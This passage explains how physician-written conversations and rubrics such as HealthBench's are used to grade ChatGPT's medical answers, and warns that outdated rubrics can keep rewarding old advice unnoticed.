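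Experts also decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's evidence that its models beat physicians depends on conversations and rubrics that physicians wrote, and physicians also reviewed about 700,000 model responses, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes working with physicians as a way both to measure progress and to improve ChatGPT's responses.

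Developers can reuse rubrics, and GPT-4.1 already predicts physicians' verdicts on HealthBench's consensus criteria about as well as another physician does, so developers will probably need fewer expert hours for each routine question. But rubrics need updating when the evidence changes. If regulators changed their advice on taking ibuprofen with ramipril, the grader would keep rewarding the old answer until somebody updated the criteria, and nobody could tell from the model's score that anything was wrong.
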